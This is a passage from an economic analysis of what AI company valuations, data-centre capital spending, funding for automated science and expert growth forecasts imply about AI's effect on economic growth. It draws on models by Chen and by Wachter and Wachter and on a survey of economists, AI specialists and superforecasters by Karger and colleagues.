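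A total of $5.5 trillion is more than the whole hypothetical market. Investors who pay today's prices must therefore expect a larger market or higher margins, or accept a return below 15%. A lower return is plausible for Anthropic, because investors usually accept lower returns on listed shares, which are easy to sell, than on private stakes.

### What the valuations imply for the economy

Even these revenues do not require explosive growth. In Peterson's main case, the two companies together would generate about $700 billion in cash in year ten, or about $290 billion with the lower return and higher margin. Dividing each figure by the share of the benefits that the companies keep gives a rough estimate of their technology's total benefit.

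| Share the companies keep | Yearly benefit if they generate $700 billion | Yearly benefit if they generate $290 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $35 trillion | $15 trillion |
| 10% | $7 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 50% | $1.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

The largest figure in the table is about the size of the US economy. The smallest is close to the roughly $0.5 trillion that AI adds to US GDP in 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, in which AI matters about as much as the internet did. Using the December prices nearly doubles every figure, but the range stays just as wide in relative terms. So we can't tell from valuations alone whether investors expect AI to transform the economy or expect two companies to keep an unusually large share of a more ordinary gain.

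The table also treats each valuation as a single forecast, but a valuation is an average over good and bad outcomes. If investors think a company has an even chance of ending up worthless, they must expect it to be worth twice its current valuation if it survives. A required return as high as 15% may already allow for some of this risk. Even so, a valuation that looks like a confident forecast of moderate success could instead reflect a small chance of enormous profits.

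### Income from discoveries

Investors who expected automated research to succeed might also expect AI companies to earn money from the discoveries, as well as from selling access to models. Anthropic's prospectus gives them some reason to, because it suggested that AI could help cure major diseases such as cancer, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

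Peterson looked for evidence of such income in 61 public documents and found plans to earn it but little actual income. In January 2026, before the March funding round, OpenAI's finance chief proposed licensing deals and payments tied to results in scientific work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo used GPT-5 to propose experiments that cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on that work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share of the income. Anthropic reportedly bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, and has teams working on enzymes and drugs.

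Discoveries would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify much of AI companies' valuations. A 5% royalty on a medicine with sales of $10 billion a year would earn an AI company $500 million a year, so it would take 140 such medicines to supply a tenth of the $700 billion in Peterson's main case. The companies could keep more by developing medicines themselves, as Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spinout, is trying to do, but they would then have to pay for trials, including those that failed.

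Peterson cannot establish how much of this income investors count on. Automated research could also raise the valuations without producing any royalties. If AI systems made their successors cheaper to develop and run, the companies would keep more of their ordinary subscription revenue as cash. Assuming a 15% return, Peterson calculates that raising the final margin from 25% to 40% reduces the revenue the two companies need by more than $1 trillion, far more than current scientific partnerships could plausibly supply.

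### Cisco, Blockbuster and Netflix

Even investors who correctly foresee a technology's success can lose money on it. Lamont's *AI and the stock market* illustrates this with three companies from 1999. Investors were right that Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, would see its revenue and profits grow enormously, but its shares were already so expensive that the price still fell. Blockbuster, a video rental chain, had more than 9,000 shops in 2004 and now has one. Netflix took much of its business but was private until 2002, so someone who owned every listed American company in 1999 owned Blockbuster and missed Netflix's early growth.

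How a stock market index responds to a new technology depends on whether the winners or the losers are listed. In the 1920s, American carmakers were mostly listed, while the businesses that bred, fed and equipped horses were almost all private, and share prices boomed. Lamont points out that if the horse businesses had been listed and the carmakers private, the same technology would have made share prices fall. He expects many of the biggest winners from AI to be companies that do not exist yet.

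Lamont presents this as the worst case for shareholders and does not think the market is in a bubble. By his argument, a flat or falling index is also weak evidence that investors expect little from AI. Research by Jay Ritter (2005), which Lamont cites, found that existing shareholders did not generally earn higher returns in countries with faster economic growth, partly because much of the growth came from new companies.

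Anthropic's history partly fits this pattern. Its valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Private investors and employees received most of that gain, but shareholders in listed companies received some of it through Amazon, which owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, and Google, which owns about 13%. The listing now lets anyone invest in Anthropic's future growth, though not in the companies that may one day displace it.

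### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also pay high prices for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who expect to lose income if AI suddenly improves. AI companies would do well if that happened, so their shares would pay out just when investors most needed the money. This would make investors willing to pay extra for the shares, much as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back.

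In the model, there is a small chance each year of what Chen calls a singularity, a single sudden jump in AI's abilities. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but ordinary households' share of it halves, so their consumption falls by 25%. The owners of private AI companies receive the rest. Dividends from listed AI companies grow from 15% of the economy to 32% of the enlarged economy, which makes them 3.2 times as large. Other companies' dividends become only 1.2 times as large.

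The price of AI shares depends on how much households would value the payout. Chen assumes a risk aversion coefficient of four, so if households' consumption falls to 0.75 of its old level, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times as much to them. In the earlier example, by contrast, the contract paid out only when everyone was richer, so each dollar was worth a quarter as much.

| Yearly chance of the jump | Price of AI shares (multiple of yearly dividends) | Price of other shares |
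|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The first row follows from Chen's formula and the others are Chen's results. A 1% chance of the jump nearly triples the price of AI shares, although it adds only about half a percentage point to expected growth in total consumption. If households instead shared equally in the gains, their consumption would rise by 50% and they would value an extra dollar less. With the same technology and probability, the formula then gives a price of about 9 times dividends for both kinds of share. So a high price for AI shares can depend more on who investors expect to lose from AI than on how much they expect it to produce.

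Chen also includes the risk of extinction, which lowers the price of AI shares. If the yearly chance of a jump is 1% and a fifth of jumps end in extinction, AI shares would sell for 20.5 times dividends instead of 26.5.

The main objection is that listed AI shares may be poor insurance. In Chen's model, much of the gain goes to the owners of private companies, which households cannot buy. This exposes households to loss and makes them want protection, but it also limits the protection available. If private companies took so much of the gain that listed AI companies' dividends grew no faster than other companies', AI shares would offer no special protection and would cost no more than other shares. Chen's argument therefore requires private companies to take enough of the gain to hurt households but leave enough for listed AI companies' dividends to grow faster than other companies'.

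The model also assumes that the people who set share prices would lose a quarter of their consumption in an AI boom. This is doubtful for wealthy investors, who own most shares and depend less on wages. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says that AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from his outline, and that its result about households blocking AI development is wrong as written. That result does not affect the model's share prices.

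Share returns could help test the insurance explanation, because people who buy insurance accept a poor return in years when nothing goes wrong. In Chen's model with a 1% yearly chance of a jump, AI shares return about 5.8% in an ordinary year and other shares about 9.7%. But if investors became more worried about AI over time, the price of AI shares would keep rising and their returns would look high. The large gains of recent years are therefore consistent with either growing fear of losing income to AI or growing confidence in AI companies' profits.

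## What spending on data centres and automated science says

Economists treat capital expenditure (capex) as a form of revealed preference. They assume that a company spent its money sensibly and infer from this what its managers must have believed.

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, and its investors require a 15% return. The equipment must earn about $40 billion in its first year: $25 billion to cover the lost value and $15 billion for the investors. A manager who expected only $30 billion wouldn't buy it. The purchase shows roughly how much money the manager expects, but not whether that money will come from automated research, office software or advertising.

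Data-centre spending is also weak evidence about the distant future. After five years the equipment would keep only 24% of its value, so a company that expected demand to arrive in 2040 would have no reason to buy chips now.

### Capital expenditure in 2026

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The figures up to 2025 come from company accounts, and those for 2026 are mostly the companies' own forecasts. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed contracts, leases and recent growth.

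| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Compared with US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The percentages for the five companies are approximate because they also build outside the United States and some of their spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's budget, for example, also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

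Most of the companies have raised their spending forecasts since the spring. Amazon now expects to spend $220 billion in 2026. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. The total is about $795 billion, or 2.5% of US GDP, using the midpoints of these ranges and the earlier figure of $65 billion for Oracle. This sum is rough because Microsoft and Oracle do not use calendar years in their accounts.

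The companies' capex now exceeds what their operations generate. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion and its operations generated $42.3 billion. Meta's figures were $34.9 billion and $32.8 billion. Amazon's capex reached $77.3 billion, about $20 billion more than analysts had forecast, and its cash outflow over twelve months was $42.4 billion, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend more in 2027. Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers' total could reach $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

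Shareholders may not have the same expectations as the managers. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after it announced its results, their largest one-day percentage fall ever. But slower advertising growth and lower profits also disappointed investors, so the fall was not only a reaction to capital spending.

### From investment to a productivity jump

Wachter and Wachter use this spending to estimate how much more productive managers think AI has become. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else, and write each sector's output as

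Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is capital and z is productivity. When z rises, another data centre becomes more profitable, and companies keep building until the last one only just earns the required return. In the model, this happens when K has grown by the same factor as z. The growth in the capital that companies want therefore reveals the growth in productivity.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace equipment losing 25% of its value a year, they owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Suppose that productivity jumped by a factor B just before 2024, and that the companies bought all the extra capital in the first year and then only replaced what wore out. This gives

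620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B] = 2,452,

so B is about 2.7. After the companies have expanded, the AI sector produces 2.7 times as much as before. Total factor productivity in the sector rises only 1.9-fold, because the extra capital accounts for the rest of the increase.

Only a quarter of the $2,452 billion had been spent by the end of 2025, and the estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the total. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The second row applies the formula above to lower spending, and the last row comes from slides that Wachter and Wachter published in May.

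| Assumption | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|
| Main case | 2.7 times |
| Spending in 2027 stays at $755 billion | 2.4 times |
| AI equipment loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2 times |
| Companies buy the extra capital at the end of the period | 3.4 to 5.0 times |

The jump is large in every row, but "productivity" has a broad meaning here. If customers became willing to pay more for the same computing power, companies would also want more data centres, and this would appear in the model as higher productivity. The figure of 2.7 is therefore not an estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

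### The three scenarios

The AI sector produced about 3.1% of US output before the jump. If the sector becomes 2.7 times as large and the rest of the economy is unaffected, GDP rises by 3.1% × 1.7, or about 5%. Wachter and Wachter call this the moderate scenario. They then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | GDP added by 2030 |
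|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Output stays finite in the "singularity" scenario. Including ordinary growth of 2.5% a year, the economy would be about 77% larger after seven years, an average growth rate of roughly 8.5% a year.

Wachter and Wachter did not derive their probabilities from investment data. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. With these probabilities, AI adds an average of 26% to GDP. If the chance of a jump were 10% in each year, the average would be 8.5%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) describes the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as unlikely extremes, but Wachter and Wachter give those two a combined probability of 75%.

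The spending implies only the moderate scenario, which is far from explosive growth. Its 5% lies between the 1.6% and 8.3% that AI adds to GDP by 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's modest and substantial scenarios. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter compared the 5% estimate, in yearly terms, to the information technology boom of the 1990s. She also agreed that it is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the benefits of cheaper AI to other industries.

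Capital spending would fall sharply after the building boom even if the managers are right. In the moderate scenario, companies eventually need to spend only $441 billion a year to replace worn-out equipment, about 60% less than the estimate for 2027. A fall in spending around 2030 would therefore not prove that the data centres were a mistake.

### What the model implies for interest rates and shares

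Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the yearly chance of another productivity jump after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a return of about 8% a year, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter assume that productivity jumps provide all of this growth. Each jump adds 170%, so the yearly chance of one must be 7% / 170%, or about 4%. If ordinary growth provided two of the seven percentage points, the chance would be 3%.

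The effect on interest rates is small. With a risk aversion coefficient of three, the real risk-free rate rises from 3.6% without AI to 3.8% in the moderate scenario and 4.2% in the singularity scenario. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares, barely changes in the moderate scenario and rises by 0.6 percentage points in the singularity scenario. The paper's headline figure, a rise of three points, applies only if the AI sector grows until it makes up the whole economy.

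In that extreme case, jumps add about 3.7 points to expected growth. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, this would raise the interest rate by the same amount. The model's rate rises by only half a point because most years have no jump, and cautious people save in case none arrives. Shares pay best when a jump has made everyone richer and an extra dollar is worth less to them, so investors demand a higher return on shares.

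The enormous budgets for data centres are compatible with ordinary yields on long-term bonds, because government borrowing and central bank policy could easily hide a rise in interest rates of half a percentage point or less.

### A race, cheap credit or a mistake

The calculation assumes that companies invest sensibly, as Jessica Wachter acknowledged when a listener asked. She thinks large American companies have usually allocated their money well. But these companies could be spending this much without expecting a productivity jump.

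The companies may be competing for market share. If five companies each expect to win most of the same market, together they will build far more than it needs. Wachter and Wachter try to allow for this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

These figures do not rule out a race to take over the market. Amazon accounted for $64 billion of the five companies' $155 billion of capex in 2022. If it expected to take over the whole market, it would want 2.4 times as much capital even if it expected no market growth or jump in productivity. Each of the other four could justify its spending in the same way, although at most one of the five could succeed in taking over the whole market.

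Some of the spending may also be defensive. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said investors were worried that AI will take business away from Google Search (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Alphabet could reasonably spend a great deal to protect its existing profits, and success would leave them unchanged.

Cheap credit explains much less. In the model, cutting the required return from 15% to 10% increases the capital that companies want by 22%. The required return would have to fall to about −4% to explain the whole 2.7-fold increase, and borrowing costs have risen during 2026.

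Credit matters more as a way for mistakes to spread. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

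Circular financing makes demand harder to judge. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends that money on the company's services, the company's revenue rises although no outside customer has paid. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic, for example, and Anthropic has agreed to use up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Some commitments also fall outside the capex totals. Wachter and Wachter count more than $70 billion of Alphabet guarantees and similar support for data centres and power supplies owned by other companies.

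Managers may also be wrong about demand. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. The cables eventually came into use, but AI chips will not last long enough for that. Company accounts may understate this danger, because Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years instead of the four that Wachter and Wachter assume. On $100 billion of servers, the longer period lowers the yearly cost from $25 billion to about $17 billion and makes profits look higher.

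### Betting on today's services

When the companies discuss their budgets, they mostly talk about products they already sell. Amazon (2026) reported that revenue at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew by 39% in the third quarter to a yearly rate of $184 billion. It expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter.

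At 40 cents a year for each dollar of equipment, Amazon's $220 billion budget for 2026 would have to earn about $88 billion a year before depreciation. Growth of 40% would add about $74 billion to AWS's yearly revenue. Only part of that revenue would be profit, but some of the new equipment replaces old equipment or is for other businesses. Amazon therefore needs several more years of rapid cloud growth, but it does not need AI to make scientific discoveries.

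Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to reach $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. Revenue would have to grow 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year to get there in ten. Either rate would be extraordinary for a company of this size, but customers' use of AI for routine office work and programming could be enough to produce it.

Meta earns its money mainly from advertising. In the third quarter it showed 10% more adverts and charged 14% more for each, which together account for nearly all of its 26% growth in revenue. TradingCenter.it cautions that these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also has the larger ambition of "personal superintelligence" for everyone (Meta, 2026). But the advertising business alone could give an investor reason to support much of the spending.

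The plans of Amazon's customers are more closely linked to automated research. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's chips, on top of Anthropic's five. At the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use, seven gigawatts would cost almost $90 billion to build. Both developers are trying to automate their own research, so Amazon's investment depends partly on companies that expect this automation to work. They also need the same chips to serve paying customers, and the contracts do not show how they will divide the chips between the two uses.

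### Money aimed at research itself

Investment in companies founded to automate science is a more direct test. Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, raised $600 million in March 2025. Lila Sciences, which builds laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, raised $550 million that year. Periodic Labs, which does similar work in physics and materials science, started with $300 million. The largest sum was the $6.2 billion reported for Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos that applies AI to engineering and manufacturing.

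| Funding in 2025 | Amount | Compared with the five companies' capex |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs, Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs | $1.45 billion | 0.4% |
| The same three and Project Prometheus | $7.65 billion | 2.0% |
| Capex of the five large technology companies | $381 billion | 100% |

The list is incomplete, but the gap is very wide. Even if the four companies raised five times as much in 2026, the total would be about $38 billion, or 5% of that year's capex. The comparison also overstates the start-ups' annual spending, because they will spread the money over several years.

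Public programmes are small too. The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for it, about what Amazon spent on capex every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. That excludes the supercomputers and laboratories the department already owns and will use for the programme. Epoch AI's estimate implies that meeting the mission's goal would add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

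Low funding does not prove that investors expect little from automated science. If innovators keep as little of the benefit as Nordhaus estimated, even investors who expect great discoveries may see little profit in funding them. Investors might also expect general-purpose models to do the research and prefer to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic.

AI companies also pay for a lot of automated research. At the rate OpenAI reported in October, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would use about $600 million of AI a year at public prices, roughly what Isomorphic Labs raised in its 2025 funding round. This work runs in the same data centres that serve customers, so capital spending totals include the equipment but don't separate out the researchers' share.

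How a company divides its computing power would be better evidence of its expectations than the size of its budget. A company that expected automated research to pay off soon would keep more chips for its own experiments, even if it had to turn customers away. It would probably also want to build much more, since the best level of AI investment in Epoch AI's GATE model is about $25 trillion. Amazon is the largest spender of the five. According to D'Innocenzio, Jassy told investors in October that the company is selling its new capacity almost as fast as it can install it.

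## What economists, superforecasters and AI specialists predict

Capital spending shows what managers expect their own companies to earn, but researchers can also ask people how fast they expect the whole economy to grow. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Most respondents expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030, yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year.

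### Who took part and what they considered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take a survey that lasted about eight hours, and 147 finished it. The AI specialists included 27 who worked for AI companies and 25 who studied AI policy. Most of the economists worked on growth and technology or on AI, and only two came from a list of Nobel laureates and other prominent economists. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced economists and North American ones. This lowered one of the main results, the economists' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress, from 4% to 3.5%.

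Respondents considered three scenarios for the end of 2030.

| Scenario | AI in research | AI in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. People still make nearly all breakthroughs. | Handles about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours |
| Moderate | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes rapid advances in fields such as solar cells, though these are improvements and not revolutions | Handles almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. |
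| Rapid | Works on its own, cuts years of research to months, weeks or days, and creates game-changing technologies such as bespoke cancer cures | Outperforms every freelance programmer. Robots can do the most demanding factory work. |

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. None explicitly includes AI research, but the autonomous researchers in the rapid scenario could presumably do that too, so the scenario comes close to full research automation and also includes capable robots. In several of the growth models described earlier, that is enough to produce explosive growth.

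Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. Before answering, they could see that an earlier group of experts had put the rapid scenario at 22%, which may have pulled their answers towards that figure. They then forecast average yearly growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. The table shows average probabilities and median growth rates.

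| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
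| 80% range for the row above | 1.0% to 7.0% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

A forecast of 2.5% is slightly optimistic compared with other forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for 2025–2029 from official bodies and private firms, including Goldman Sachs, Deloitte and the Conference Board. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Even the 3.5% that economists expect under rapid progress is below the US economy's average growth rate from 1992 to 2001.

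### Why rapid progress changes the forecast so little

It may seem odd that economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still forecast ordinary growth. Their answers are consistent, though, because they expect even very capable AI to have a small effect. For 2045–2049, the median economist forecasts growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

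0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5% = 2.6%,

which is close to the 2.5% they gave as their overall forecast. The calculation is rough, since medians do not average exactly.

If the economists became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only about one percentage point. It depends much more on how much growth they expect rapid progress to cause. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth above 30% a year. If economists kept their 14% probability of rapid progress but expected 30% growth in that scenario, their average forecast would be 6.3%.

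Another survey gives some evidence of this. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a larger group of specialists surveyed every month, answered a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. But the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both, and for 2045–2049 it was 3.0% on the panel and 2.5% in the main survey. The two groups of economists differ in other ways, which may also have affected their answers.

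Both surveys had closed by early March 2026, before much of the progress described earlier. For example, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the slow scenario, where AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Economists asked today would probably give that scenario less weight. But if they moved the whole 39% to the moderate scenario, their expected growth for 2045–2049 would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

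### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Forecasters could disagree about growth because they expect AI to improve at different rates, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. The economist Tom Cunningham compiled 14 growth forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that they differ mostly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts and concluded the opposite, that the economists disagree mostly about how the same AI would affect the economy.

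| Source of variation in growth forecasts for 2025–2029 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the rest as disagreement about AI's progress. The pattern for 2045–2049 is similar.

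However, the 0.3% does not mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The figure is small mainly because of how the calculation works:

disagreement about progress = (growth if progress is rapid − growth otherwise)² × variance of the probabilities for rapid progress.

The published shares imply that the difference in brackets is about one percentage point. If economists had expected a difference of ten points, the same disagreement over probabilities would have counted about 100 times as much, making it roughly twice as large as their disagreement about effects. So the result applies to people who think AI's progress makes little difference to growth, and it does not refute Cunningham's account of why such people disagree with forecasters who expect an explosion.

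The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts economists' disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about AI's effects. This probably accounts for only one or two of the 16 percentage points.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could accept the rapid scenario and still picture different technology. Respondents whose written answers departed from the descriptions usually assumed that AI would be better at cognitive work and that robots would be less capable. Karger and colleagues doubt that this affected the decomposition much. Assuming less capable robots could still have lowered the growth forecasts, because people would have to do a large part of the economy's work.

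The AI specialists disagree with one another much more than the economists do. If AI progresses rapidly, the middle half of the economists' forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049 runs from 3.0% to 4.5%, compared with 3.1% to 10% for the AI specialists. The specialists' median is 5.3%, but a quarter of them expect growth of at least 10% in this scenario.

### The reasons economists gave

Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. One wrote that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset part of AI's benefit, or shortages of power and chips to limit it. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

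Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. The first growth question covers a period that ends almost a year before the date of the scenarios, so the AI in those scenarios would have had little time to affect growth. By 2045–2049, firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt it. One economist put the lag for earlier technologies at two to four decades and expected AI to spread faster. If so, much of the benefit should have arrived by the late 2040s.

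Part of it may also fall in years the survey didn't cover, since respondents forecast growth up to 2030 and after 2045 but not in between. If the economy grew by 10% a year from 2031 to 2040 and by 2% in all other years, it would grow to 2.6 times its size over that decade, but the correct answer to both questions would still be 2%. The same economist assumed that most of AI's one-time boost to the level of output would be over by the late 2040s.

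Forecasts of household income suggest that few economists expected a hidden boom. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected the typical household's real income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, a gain of 24%. This is hard to reconcile with their growth forecasts, which would make the economy about 2.3 times as large over 25 years. Economists expected workers' share of income to fall from 55% to 45%, but total pay would still rise by more than 80%, and population growth would absorb only part of that. Either they expected most of the extra pay to go to better-paid people, or they did not check their answers against each other.

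### What respondents expected from science

Karger and colleagues found that economists thought AI could add most to growth by speeding up research and development. One expected moderate effects in every scenario except through innovation, where faster progress could be a "game changer". The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 also often cited scientific breakthroughs, and expected gains from science to far outweigh problems such as ageing and political conflict. One economist in this group, who forecast 4% growth, thought AI would reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 whatever happened before 2030.

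The economists' median forecast for 2045–2049 is that total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of technological progress, will grow 1.1% a year in the slow scenario and 2.5% in the rapid one, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Epoch AI credits research with 0.4 points a year. If that contribution rose in proportion to the pace of research, an extra 1.4 points would require research to go about 4.5 times as fast.

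The rapid scenario describes a larger speed-up than that, since cutting a two-year project to two months makes it 12 times as fast. The economists must therefore expect much of the gain not to reach the rest of the economy, perhaps because of trials, construction and slow adoption. Some also pointed out that AI needs so many data centres that much of its contribution would count as extra capital, not TFP.

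Respondents also relied on past growth, superforecasters most of all. The survey displayed recent decades of data next to each question, and Karger and colleagues think this may have kept the forecasts too close to the historical rate. Davidson points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but that growth of the world economy accelerated over the 10,000 years before that. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can replace workers, higher output could again pay for more labour, and recent growth would be a poor guide to future growth.

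### The chance of a boom

Median forecasts reveal little about whether respondents take a boom seriously, so Karger and colleagues also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles. They fitted a bell curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves to estimate the chance that growth averages more than 10% a year in 2045–2049.

| | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
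| AI specialists | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.8% | 7.4% |

These figures are probably too low, because a bell curve gives extreme outcomes little weight and Karger and colleagues capped the tails at 10% growth to limit the influence of outliers. Under rapid progress, a quarter of AI specialists gave a median forecast of 10% growth or more, and their forecasts by themselves imply at least a 12% chance of growth that high.

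Some individual answers were far more extreme than the group results. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% for a future in which human economic activity had ceased. One superforecaster entered −100% as the 10th percentile, after estimating a 40% chance of human extinction if AI reached human-level general intelligence. An economist also entered −100% at the low end for 2050, and 20% growth at the high end. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 were fairly ordinary, at 3.8% and 3.5%.

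Some other estimates of the chance of a boom are much higher. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in explosive growth, but Karger and colleagues report that the pair put the chance at roughly 50% by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. That estimate covers five more decades than the survey did. The bet between Moll, Ho and their opponents covers a much shorter period, and its odds imply a 20% chance that US income per person will jump 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. A single year of very fast growth is more likely than a five-year average above 10%, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 20% and 1%.

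### Task-based estimates

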